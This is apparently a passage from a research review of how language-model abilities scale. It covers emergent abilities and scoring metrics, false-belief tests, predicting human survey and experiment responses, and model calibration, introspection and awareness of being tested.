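A model can give the right answer a higher probability and still score worse, as an invented example shows. A small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 and three wrong ones 0.01 each. The right answer has 40% of the total probability on the four options, the largest share, so the model is marked correct. A larger model gives the right answer 0.10, five times as much, but gives one tempting wrong answer 0.15 and the other two 0.01 each. The right answer's share falls to 37%, and accuracy on this question drops from 1 to 0. The Brier score,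 on which lower is better, also worsens, from 0.48 to 0.71.

Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) calculated the correlation between compute and score for each question, using checkpoints and finished models from five open model families. On ARC Challenge, the harder part of ARC, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log probability of the right answer. When they instead divided the probability of the right answer by the total probability of the listed options, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for only 40% of questions. The share was lower still for accuracy, and using the Brier score did not restore the correlations that the division had weakened. The other tests showed similar patterns.

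This corrects an important point in the earlier paper. A continuous metric can remove a step from a chart without making the score predictable, because the score can still depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. Fluctuations in those probabilities do not simply cancel out across questions, since a shift between two wrong options matters only if one of them can beat the right answer. The probability of wrong options also tends to rise with compute, though the size of the increase varies by orders of magnitude between questions. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore think it may be possible to forecast these probabilities separately, but they have not done so.

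The result concerns forecasting performance on individual questions from compute, in models with at most 13 billion parameters. Ruan and colleagues' accurate forecasts on emergent tasks do not contradict it, because they used test scores as inputs, and those scores already contain some information about how a model handles tempting wrong answers.

### A turning point at a given loss

If pass/fail scoring alone produced the apparent thresholds, they should disappear under a continuous metric. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, report two tests on which the thresholds remained. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on one mixture of English and Chinese text. In the main experiment, they tracked three models as they trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, and plotted scores on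 12 tests against pretraining loss instead of compute.

On eight tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, the mathematics problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores for models of all three sizes stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Models of different sizes with the same loss also had about the same scores. Within this recipe, it apparently made no difference whether compute had gone into parameters or text, as long as the resulting loss was the same. That is a further reason to doubt Maia Polo and colleagues' estimate that reasoning depends mostly on parameters.

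Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability of the right answer, which also stayed flat until the loss reached 2.2. The Brier score began to improve earlier, as Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) would expect, but until the turning point it was no better than 0.75. A model that knows nothing and gives each of four options 25% gets that score:

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

If right answers are spread evenly over four options, a model that always puts 100% on the first option would have an average Brier score of 1.5. That score could fall to 0.75, the value for guessing evenly, if the model became less confident without learning any answers. Du and colleagues make a good case that the early improvement was of this kind. A smooth Brier curve is weak evidence that an ability is present unless the score falls below 0.75.

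Du and colleagues did not apply continuous metrics to the mathematics problems. Those problems require several correct steps, so p^k, the chance of getting all k steps right, could explain the flat stretch there. On MMLU and C-Eval, the turning point might mark when models learn to handle the multiple-choice format, since training on the test task can move MMLU's threshold a long way. However, scores on RACE, a reading test that also uses multiple-choice questions with worked examples, improved from the start, which counts against that explanation. Du and colleagues think the tests differ in this way because of their difficulty.

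The claim that abilities are absent before the turning point holds up better here than the claims that they appear suddenly and unpredictably. Scores rise gradually after the turning point, so the charts show a bend rather than a jump. Accuracy shows no trend to extrapolate while loss is above 2.2, but once researchers know where the bend is, they can forecast when a model trained on the same text will reach it. They cannot apply the 2.2 figure to other developers' models, because loss depends on the text and the tokenizer. Du and colleagues also warn that there may be no further turning points at larger scales.

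### The same model trained many times

Because these studies mostly rely on one training run per size, a jump may also reflect a lucky run. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models hundreds of times with different random seeds. For one task, they trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

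At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, those that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and those that had not, with few in between. As models grew, the share of runs that reached at least 20% accuracy rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs. But the most common result jumped from failure to success at one size. A single run per size would probably show a jump too.

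Suppose successful training runs score 80%, failed runs score 5%, and the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%. The average score then rises in a straight line from 12.5% to 72.5%. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single jump, which could fall between any two neighboring sizes. In most other cases, the scores would go up and down. Whichever pattern appears, compute has the same effect, with each step up in size adding 20 percentage points to the chance of success.

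Zhao and colleagues tested whether exact-match scoring had created the two clusters. They rescored each answer by its highest loss on any one token, a continuous measure, and the clusters remained. This measure is still closer to all-or-nothing scoring than an average would be, because it depends only on the worst token. But they also found two clusters under ordinary loss, in a task where models turned statements into questions and in an experiment with Qwen2.5.

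The Qwen2.5 experiment started from the finished model with 500 million parameters because repeating pretraining was too expensive. The model's last attention layer and output layer were replaced with random numbers, and it was trained further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most models scored near zero because they did not answer in the right format. With 10%, one cluster remained near zero and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around chance or better. The clusters therefore differed mostly in whether the models answered in the right format, and many of the "successful" models knew little more than how to name an option.

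The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored about as well as guessing or better in every run with 10% MMLU questions. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to scale, but they trained the larger model for five passes over the data and the smaller one for two, so part of the difference could come from longer training. All 80 runs also started from the same pretrained weights, apart from the replaced layers. It is not known how often full pretraining runs of a large model would split into two groups. *PolyPythias* can't answer this, because its ten runs per size could easily miss a rare success.

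The addition task also had a real minimum model size. Models with a single layer were perfect on numbers of the lengths they had trained on but never managed longer ones. When Zhao and colleagues varied depth, successes appeared abruptly at three layers. Most three-layer runs still failed, so a study with one run per size would probably place the threshold too high. These are tiny networks on an artificial task. They show that a sharp, real threshold in capacity can exist, but not that any threshold seen in a commercial model is of this kind.

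### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

A flat average can also hide changes that cancel out. In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) tested 56 models from 19 families and sorted MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. They scored each question by −(1 − s)², where s is the right option's share of the probability. This score ignores how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong options.

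Under a continuous metric, scores on the hardest questions first fell with compute and then rose, while scores on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. Below about 3 × 10²² FLOP the two trends roughly offset each other, so the average hardly moved; above that point both rose. Overall scores on MMLU and an arithmetic task still climbed sharply after the threshold, but the continuous metric removed the jump on a set of questions in Persian, where scores rose smoothly.

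Wu and Lo suggest that on hard questions, models first learn an easier task that leads them to wrong answers. One question asks which way heat doesn't flow. Small models gave the right option a probability of only 18% on average, and gave 29% to an option that would be right without "doesn't". A somewhat better model that gets the physics right but overlooks the negation would do worse than one that guesses.

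Wu and Lo counted a question as easy if models below the threshold did well on it, but those models were mostly guessing. In their example of an easy question, about public support for Social Security in 1935, small models gave the four options 44, 30, 17 and 9%, in the order listed, and the first was right. In the heat example, the last was right. Some questions may therefore have counted as easy only because their right answers were in positions that small models favor. If so, part of the pattern would reflect how those preferences change. Pooling 19 model families is also a problem because training recipes vary along with compute.

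Wu and Lo also used the two trends for forecasting. They fitted separate curves to easy and hard questions using only models below the threshold, extended both, averaged them, and converted the result to accuracy. On MMLU, this method captured the coming rise, which a standard S-curve fitted to the same models missed. On arithmetic, the S-curve did reasonably well but missed the acceleration. The result suggests that weaker models' answers contain information that is lost in their average score. This was not a true forecast, however, because Wu and Lo used the stronger models' scores to locate the threshold and chose flexible curves that suited shapes they had already seen.

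### What a smooth metric leaves unsettled

*Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. People disagree partly because they treat the three claims as one, even though the evidence bears on each differently.

| Source | Absence | Sharpness | Unpredictability | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) | Against, for arithmetic | Against, for arithmetic and some multiple-choice tasks | Against, but without forecasting a new model | GPT-3, LaMDA, small image networks |
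| Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) | No direct evidence | No direct evidence | For, on individual multiple-choice questions | Five open families, up to 13 billion parameters |
| Du and colleagues | For, on two exams | Against: a bend, then a gradual rise | For, until the turning point is known | Own models, up to 32 billion parameters |
| Zhao and colleagues | For, below a minimum size | For single runs, against for averages | For single runs | Tiny models; partly reset Qwen2.5 models |
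| Wu and Lo | Partly against: a flat average hides trends | For, on two of three tasks | Weakly against | 56 models from 19 families |

The claim that scaling generally produces sudden gains has the least support. Some abilities do seem to be absent in smaller models, but showing this requires a large test set and a metric on which guessing has a known score. How well gains can be predicted depends on which measurements the forecaster can use. Accuracy alone is a poor guide near chance, and finer measurements help by an amount that varies with the task.

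The threshold still matters to someone using the model, even when a smooth metric shows gradual improvement. An accountant cannot use a sum that has four of its five digits right. If a model has to complete 20 steps in a row without an error, raising its success rate per step from 90% to 99% raises its chance of finishing from 12% to 82%, so it goes from usually failing to usually succeeding. The same applies to a dangerous task such as breaking into a computer network. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that the best metric depends on what people want, and that human judgments of usefulness may have thresholds. The continuous metric is useful as an early warning because p can rise from 0.6 to 0.8 while the pass/fail score is still close to zero.

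Pass/fail scoring also distorts estimates of how much compute contributes relative to other factors. Suppose better post-training raises per-token accuracy, p, by 0.05 on a task that requires ten correct tokens. The pass/fail score rises by less than one point for a small model with p = 0.60, but by 25 points for a larger model with p = 0.90. Researchers who tested only the small model would conclude that post-training hardly matters, while those who tested only the large one would conclude that it matters a great deal, although the gain per token is identical. The same problem affects theory-of-mind tests that require several right answers per story, so the slope of their pass/fail scores is weak evidence about the effect of compute unless researchers also report the scores for single answers.

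## Theory of mind and predicting people

Michal Kosinski compared 11 language models on false-belief tests in a 2023 preprint, published in PNAS in 2024. He wanted stories that no model could have memorized, so a research assistant who did not know his hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, according to Keller and Eisenmann. Some resembled the story of Sally's sandwich. In others, a character found a closed container with a misleading label, such as a bag of popcorn marked "chocolate", and the model had to say what the character thought was inside. GPT-4 scored 75%, and Kosinski concluded from this that either theory of mind had emerged spontaneously in language models or the classic tests do not measure it.

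Hu and colleagues reject that choice with an analogy. Psychologists test whether an animal recognizes itself by putting a red dot on its forehead and showing it a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera registers a red dot. The robot would pass the test, but passing would not prove either that the robot recognizes itself or that the test is useless for children.

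The size of the improvement is hard to judge from the share of tasks solved. Suppose each task has eight scenarios, a model gets credit only if it answers all eight correctly, and an older model solves 20% of the tasks. If errors are independent, the p^k formula gives the accuracy per scenario:

- Older model: 0.20^(1/8) ≈ 0.82
- GPT-4: 0.75^(1/8) ≈ 0.965

Under those assumptions, a gain of less than 15 points in accuracy per scenario produces a gain of 55 points in tasks solved. But errors on eight versions of one story probably cluster, which makes the older model's accuracy uncertain. It got 90% of the scenarios right if it missed one in every task it failed, but 20% if it missed all eight.

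Strict scoring has the advantage of giving no credit to a model that always names the object's original place. If half the scenarios involve a false belief and half a true one, such a model gets half of them right but solves no tasks. Estimating the effect of compute requires both the strict score and the score per scenario.

### Altered stories and logic puzzles

Tomer Ullman, one of Hu's co-authors, argued in 2023 that models pass these tests without tracking beliefs. He changed the stories slightly to remove the false belief. In one version the bag is transparent, so the character can see the popcorn despite the label. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-3.5 passed many of the original stories but failed the altered ones. If models have learned only how such stories usually end, a larger model may score higher just because it has learned that pattern better.

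Pi and colleagues replied in 2025 that many of these mistakes are not about beliefs. A model that has never seen a transparent bag may not infer that a person can see through it, and many of the errors disappeared when Pi and colleagues stated this explicitly. Hu and colleagues likewise warn that altered stories can test general reasoning as well as theory of mind. Knowledge of everyday objects tends to increase with model size, so scores on Ullman's stories could rise with compute even if larger models track beliefs no better than small ones.

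Models also seem to score lower on new stories than on published ones. Strachan and colleagues (2024) used many existing tests and found that GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and did better than them on irony. Chen and colleagues (2024) wrote their own tests and also found that larger models did better, but GPT-4 scored about 10 points below people on every task. The difference could be because GPT-4 had trained on the older tests, but the two sets of tests also differ in content.

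*MindGames* (Sileo and Lernould, 2023) uses generated logic puzzles about who knows what instead of stories. In a classic example, Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether they know if they are. Both say no. Alice can now work out that she is muddy, because if her forehead were clean, Bob would have known that he was the muddy one. The model has to judge whether a statement about each puzzle is true or false, and a logic program supplies the correct answer. Two language researchers averaged 94% on this task.

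Sileo and Lernould tested seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Size made no difference when the prompt contained no solved examples, but larger models did better when it contained five. They also tested four GPT-3 models, whose sizes they had to assume, and found no clear trend. They concluded that the improvement Kosinski saw did not come from a robust ability to reason about knowledge.

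That conclusion is a little too strong, because these puzzles are much harder than the story about Sally. A logic program solves all of them, as Sileo and Lernould point out, and few people would credit it with theory of mind. The Pythia result is also ambiguous. Five examples show a model what kind of answer to give, so the larger models may just have made better use of them.

Training on the task made a large difference. Sileo and Lernould trained a small network, with 44 million parameters excluding its vocabulary, on 11,200 puzzles to find those with shortcuts, and it scored 83%. A much larger Pythia model's low score may therefore reflect a lack of training on these puzzles more than a lack of compute. In an informal check, GPT-3.5 solved 12 of 20 puzzles and GPT-4 solved 14. This is weak evidence of their ability, since random guessing would get 14 or more right about 6% of the time.

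### One set of stories, 41 models

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, using only models with published weights. Their 192 passages come from a 2023 study and consist of 12 stories in 16 versions each. In every story, one character puts an object in one place and a second character moves it to another. The first character sees the move in only half the versions. The last sentence stops before naming the place, and reads either "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the". The versions also differ in which place they mention first and which they mention last, so a model cannot do well by always repeating the most recent one.

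Trott and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two places. They call a model sensitive to the character's knowledge if it gives the original place a relatively higher probability when the character has missed the move. The measure is continuous, so a model can be sensitive and still get many passages wrong. Of the 41 models, 14 were sensitive after a correction for the number of tests.

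Accuracy averaged 56.4%, not far above the 50% that guessing gives. The best models, all versions of OLMo 2 13B, reached 74.5%. The 613 people in the original study, who read one passage each, were right 82.7% of the time.

Trott and colleagues regressed the models' accuracy on parameter count, number of training tokens (both on a logarithmic scale) and instruction tuning. Together these explained 44% of the variation in accuracy. Only parameter count had a significant effect, of 8 points for each tenfold increase (95% confidence interval roughly 4 to 12).

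The regression as reported has no term for model family, so the 8 points mix differences within families with differences between them. The sample includes only one size each of Gemma 2 and Llama 3, so only Pythia, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 allow comparisons between sizes trained with roughly the same recipe. Family does matter here, since models from the same family clustered together when Trott and colleagues mapped them by how similarly they answered.

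For the same reason, the regression provides little evidence about the effect of more training text. Most of the variation in training tokens is between five model families, which also differ in data and release date, so a real benefit of more text could easily fail to reach significance.

The confidence interval is probably too narrow as well, because 21 of the 41 models are instruction-tuned versions, which generally share their pretraining with a base model in the sample.

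In a separate check on seven larger models, all were sensitive to the character's knowledge, but the best, Llama 3 70B Instruct, scored only 73.4%. That is a point lower than OLMo 2 13B, although the regression predicts that a 70-billion-parameter model will score about 6 points higher than a 13-billion-parameter one with the same training. Either the training recipe or chance therefore offset a more than fivefold difference in size.

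### Larger models do worse on true beliefs

In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) gave the same 192 passages to 17 open-weight models (their list has 18) and included the missing term. Their regression has a random intercept for each version of each model family, so Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 can start from different levels. It also lets the effect of size differ between true and false beliefs, and between "thinks" and an action phrase such as "goes to get".

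Larger models were more accurate on false-belief passages, where the character had missed the move, and less accurate on true-belief passages, where the character had seen it. People also found the true-belief passages somewhat harder, but the difference was far larger in the models.

The published size effect is 0.05 in log-odds per billion parameters. In a regression like this, such a coefficient normally describes one baseline combination, here probably base models completing false-belief passages with "thinks", rather than an average over the test. The regression also uses size in billions of parameters instead of its logarithm, so going from 1 to 2 billion counts the same as going from 69 to 70 billion. The few models with 70 billion parameters therefore strongly influence the estimate. Distillation could also bias it, since the sample includes small Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models.

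OLMo 2 gives clearer evidence because Kouwenhoven and colleagues report results for four model sizes in that family. They also searched the training sources that might have contained the passages and did not find them. The table shows accuracy at the end of pretraining. Each of the first four rows covers 48 passages.

| Passages | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
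| False belief, "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| True belief, "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |
| Average | 52% | 57% | 64% | 73% |
| Knowledge gap, "goes to get" | 2 points | 4 points | 44 points | 58 points |
| Knowledge gap, "thinks" | 4 points | 25 points | 13 points | 33 points |

The knowledge gap in the last two rows is how often the model names the original place when the character missed the move, minus how often it does so when the character saw the move. A perfect model would have a gap of 100 points. The gap would be zero if the model's answers didn't depend on what the character knew, whichever place it named more often.

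Larger models take more account of what the character knows, especially with "goes to get", where the gap grows from 2 points to 58. They are also more likely to name the original place, most of all after "thinks". With "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model named the original place in 94% of the passages where that was right and in 81% of those where it was wrong. Its near-perfect score on false beliefs came mostly from this tendency.

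The apparent benefit of size therefore depends on which passages are included. Average accuracy rises by about 14 points per tenfold increase in parameters. With only the false-belief passages, it would rise by 42 points, about three times as much, and with only the true-belief passages, it would fall by 14.

Even the 14 points are provisional, because they come from four models, each trained once, and the larger models had more training text. The two studies also differ on which OLMo 2 model is best. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the 32-billion-parameter model scored 9 points higher than the 13-billion-parameter one, while Trott and colleagues found that the smaller model scored higher. The two groups used different checkpoints and calculated word probabilities differently. Such choices seem to affect scores about as much as a severalfold change in model size.

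### Why "thinks" changes the answer

English speakers often use "thinks" when they doubt what someone believes or know it to be false. "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" would sound odd if the speaker knew that Bo had gone, since "knows" would fit better. A model could learn from ordinary text that "thinks" tends to introduce a mistake. It would then favor the object's old location, which is the right answer when the person's belief is false but not when it is true.

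Trott and colleagues found the same bias in people, about as strong as in the average model they tested. The bias was stronger in the larger models in their sample, but Kouwenhoven and colleagues found it about equally strong at every size. Post-training also changed the bias, with instruction-tuned models depending less on the word "thinks" to get false beliefs right and models trained for reasoning depending on it more.

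Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested whether this wording causes the bias by altering the internal activations of the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B. They recorded the activations at the last token of pairs of matching passages, one with "thinks" and one with "goes to get", and averaged the differences. They could then add this average, called a steering vector, to the activations or subtract it while the model processed a new passage. They calculated the vector for each story from the other 11, so it contained nothing specific to the story they tested.

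The vector worked best in layers 10 to 12. Adding it to "goes to get" passages raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true ones, as if the text had said "thinks". Subtracting it had the opposite effect. The results fit this pattern less neatly when the vector was added to passages that already had "thinks", where accuracy fell on false beliefs and changed little on true ones.

The experiment is good evidence that the wording changes the answer through these activations. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the word "thinks" alone, because the two sentences differ in more than the verb. "Thinks the keys are in the" describes where the keys are, while "goes to get the keys from the" describes fetching them. Testing other verbs, such as "believes", "assumes" and "knows", would help show whether the effect comes from "thinks" itself or from the other differences.

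In the OLMo 2 checkpoints, the 7-billion-parameter model passed 80% on a grammar test within about 25 billion tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on the belief passages. The paper elsewhere calls the delay 25-fold, so the exact ratio is unclear. Grammar scores then stayed high, while belief scores went up and down. In this analysis, Kouwenhoven and colleagues counted an answer as right only if the model got both the "thinks" and the "goes to get" versions of a passage right. By this measure, the smaller models were better at true beliefs by the end of pretraining, and the larger ones were better at false beliefs.

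More training text therefore did not steadily improve the score. A researcher who tested only one checkpoint could have measured the score at a peak or a dip, which is another reason to be careful with single results from finished models.

### Predicting what people will say and do

Theory of mind is useful because it helps predict behavior, and researchers can test prediction directly. Trott and colleagues measured how well each model's probabilities matched the answers people gave to the same passages. The best model accounted for 26% of the variation between passages, and each tenfold increase in parameters added about 9 percentage points.

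Social scientists want to use language models in place of survey respondents and experimental subjects. On *SimBench*, a benchmark that combines 20 data sets on topics from moral decisions to economic choices, the best models scored 40.8 out of 100. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size but did not improve when models used more compute to answer.

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, separated compute from recipe more carefully. They reused the 85 models that Held and colleagues had trained on filtered web pages, all with the same architecture as Alibaba's Qwen3, and measured how the loss on three kinds of prediction fell as compute rose from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP:

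- Opinions: how people of a given country, age, sex, education, class, religiosity and type of settlement answered the World Values Survey.
- Behavior: which option a participant in a psychology experiment chose next, given the choices and rewards so far.
- Later life: how an American answered a survey question in 2019, given the same person's answers since 1986.

The models learned to predict people from web text alone, and their loss fell with training compute in all three areas. The fitted lines accounted for 85% of the variation in loss for opinions, 97% for behavior and 88% for later life.

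These models are too weak to show how loss relates to accuracy, so Ziems and colleagues measured that relationship in 35 released base models from several families. They combined it with the relationship between compute and loss to estimate how much more compute better predictions would need. In one experiment, participants chose repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards. The best released model predicted 72% of the choices, and they estimate that reaching 90% would take about 40 times the compute.

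Improving predictions about later life would take far more compute. The best model, Yi-1.5-34B, was right 65% of the time, and gaining 5 more points would take over 1,000 times its training compute. By the 6ND formula, that is more than 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which exceeds the largest training run on Epoch AI's list. Ziems and colleagues put the ceiling on accuracy at 77%. These estimates are rough because they extend a trend far beyond the models used to establish it.

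The link between a model's general ability and how well it predicted people's opinions varied by country. Among the released models, general ability accounted for 60% of the variation in how well they matched Canadian answers but only 6% for Pakistani answers. Ziems and colleagues counted mentions of large cities in a billion tokens of web text and found 27,107 for Canada, 3,627 for Pakistan and 761 for Myanmar. The link with general ability tended to be stronger for regions with more mentions.

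One of their forecasts looks too optimistic. They measure the mismatch between predicted and actual opinions with KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The best model scored 0.48 for Myanmar, and they estimate that 83 times the compute could bring this close to zero. But in their own formula, loss falls as a power of compute, so it never reaches zero. With the slope they report, 83 times the compute would cut the mismatch to a third, or about 0.16, which would still be a large improvement.

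### Which human habits do not become easier to predict

Ziems and colleagues do not expect scale to improve predictions in eight of the 22 psychology experiments they list. The next table shows five of these, with two others for comparison. Each number is an r², the share of variation that a fitted relationship explains, where 1 is a perfect fit. The first column of numbers comes from the 85 controlled models and the other two from released models.

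| What participants did | Compute and loss | Loss and accuracy | General ability and loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose among options with independent rewards | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Searched a very large set of options | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Chose among options with correlated rewards | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Learned related tasks that may need different strategies | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Learned new tasks without forgetting old ones | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
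| Chose between gambles | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Weighed exploring against immediate reward | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

Only one of the eight experiments showed no effect of compute on loss. Its options had related rewards, so participants could use what they learned about one to guess the value of another. In most of the other seven, loss fell as compute increased, but lower loss barely predicted higher accuracy. This pattern was clearest in the experiment on risk aversion, which used gambles.

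Ziems and colleagues conclude that scale does not help models match human biases such as risk aversion. Low accuracy does not establish this, because accuracy is a pass/fail metric. Suppose people take a gamble 60% of the time. A model that gives the gamble a probability of 51% predicts "take it" every time and is right in 60% of cases. A better model that gives it 60% makes the same prediction and has the same accuracy. Only the loss improves, from 0.689 to 0.673. The second model is more useful to a researcher who wants to know how many people will take the gamble.

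To test whether the models only lacked practice, they also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion on the psychology data, then looked again at the experiments in the last five rows. The largest model was still not significantly better than the smallest in four of them, including the one on gambles, but it was significantly better in the one on exploring. Results on two experiments that had improved with compute before fine-tuning also improved with size afterwards, so the method can detect an effect, but with only three or four sizes per family it could miss a small one.

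They attribute the failures to differences between human shortcuts and the models' when rewards are correlated, tasks conflict or individuals vary a great deal. This explanation fits some experiments better than others. They say the experiments with the strongest improvement had independent rewards, but one of these is Charley Wu and colleagues' *Generalization guides human exploration in vast decision spaces* (2018), which, judging by its title, is about people using one option to learn about others.

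Controlled and cross-family comparisons gave very different results in the same experiment. Among the 85 models trained with one recipe, more compute clearly lowered the loss, but among released models, general ability was almost unrelated to it. With correlated rewards, compute made no difference in the controlled models, but the more capable released models predicted people better. This ability may develop only above 10²⁰ FLOP, or something in the released models' training other than compute may produce it. The fine-tuned models are weak evidence for the second explanation, since all of them were pretrained with far more than 10²⁰ FLOP and the larger ones still did no better.

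## Self-knowledge and awareness of being tested

A language model that can predict which option a person will choose may also be able to predict whether its own answer is right. Self-knowledge includes this ability, knowing facts about oneself, and evaluation awareness (telling a test from ordinary use). A model can do well on one and badly on another, so each needs to be measured separately. The effect of model size is most disputed for evaluation awareness, where two studies used nearly the same method and reached opposite conclusions.

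### Knowing what one knows

A model's confidence is calibrated if its answers are right as often as the confidence implies, for instance 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Confidence is sensitive if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that gets 60% of questions right and reports 60% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity, so its confidence cannot help a user find the errors. A common measure of sensitivity is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 if confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and 1 if it separates them perfectly.

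Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Anthropic trained all four on 850 billion tokens, so their training compute differs only because of their size, ranging from 4 × 10²¹ to 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND formula. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, calibration improved with size in almost every case. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", even the largest model became less accurate and worse calibrated, because it chose that option too rarely.

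The models then proposed answers and estimated the probability that each was true. Answers that a model rated above 50% were right more often than its answers overall, and this gap was wider for larger models. It was wider even though larger models had the harder task, because each model judged its own answers and models of every size found small models' answers easier to judge.

Some scores make small models look better on this test than they are. Suppose a small model solves 2% of programming problems and reports 2% confidence every time, which gives it a Brier score of 0.02. A larger model that solves half of them and reports 50% every time gets 0.25, which is much worse. Both models have an AUROC of 0.5, because neither one's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

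In another experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would get it right. The model generated 30 answers to each trivia question, and if 20 were right, it learned to predict about a 67% chance of success. The largest model's AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. Larger models generally did better on tasks they hadn't been trained on. But training the same 52-billion-parameter model on four kinds of task, including LAMBADA, raised its LAMBADA AUROC to 0.85.

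A model can do well on these tests by judging how hard a question is, without knowing anything about itself in particular. Most people would guess that a model is more likely to know the capital of France than the birthplace of a minor medieval poet. Kadavath and colleagues raise this concern. They compared two models of about equal ability that had trained on different text, and found the models somewhat better at predicting their own successes than each other's. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports no such advantage in the confidence that models state in words. A model's estimate of a question's difficulty predicted another model's performance about as well as its own. If that holds widely, larger models score better mainly because they judge the difficulty of questions better.

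Post-training can also distort comparisons between model sizes. A version of Anthropic's model trained with human feedback looked badly calibrated, but Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed this by making all its probabilities less extreme by a constant factor. This does not change which option ranks highest, so the model had probably kept most of the information needed for calibration. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that training with human feedback also worsened GPT-4's calibration, and that confidence stated in words and confidence calculated from token probabilities measure different things.

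Newer comparisons across model sizes show no consistent trend. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) let models withdraw their answers and compared how often they withdrew wrong and right ones. The difference grew with size in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, from 17 points to 22 and then 28, though OpenAI has not published the models' sizes. It was flat in Google's Gemma, at 18, 18 and 17 points for models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. It fell in Alibaba's Qwen from 30 points at 80 billion parameters to 22 at 235 billion and 11 at 480 billion, but the largest model was specialized for programming, so the drop may have little to do with size. A survey, *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), describes the evidence on size as a few data points, from models with fewer than 9 billion parameters or from proprietary models of undisclosed size.

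### Facts about oneself and reports on internal states

The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) describes it as covering seven components of situational awareness. In one component, models judge whether a short text comes from a test or from real use, and this component has become the standard material for studying evaluation awareness.

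Larger models know more facts, including facts about language models, so a model's higher score on questions about itself is weak evidence of better self-knowledge unless the models compared have similar general knowledge. *AwarenessBench* (2026), which compares models from different families, reports overall scores from 45.8 to 66.1 and finds that larger and more advanced models tend to do better. Scores varied more on the separate kinds of awareness than overall (standard deviations of 6.8 to 9.6 points, compared with 6.5), so a model that was strong on one kind was often weaker on another.

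Introspection, a model's ability to report on its own internal state, is harder to fake with general knowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested it by concept injection. Lindsey calculated a steering vector for a word such as "dust", much as Kouwenhoven and colleagues did for "thinks", and added it to the model's activations while the model processed unrelated text. The model then had to report whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could often do both.

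Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that asking small models whether they detect an injected thought does not work as a test of introspection. In Llama 3.1 8B, injection made the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, including whether the Moon is made of green cheese. The shift toward "yes" was almost identical for the introspection question and the control questions (a correlation of 0.999 across 40 settings). This bias may not affect every model. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that in the Qwen and Llama models it tested, injection led to fewer false claims than reports of an injected thought. However, those models often named the wrong concept, which suggests they could detect a disturbance without being able to identify its content.

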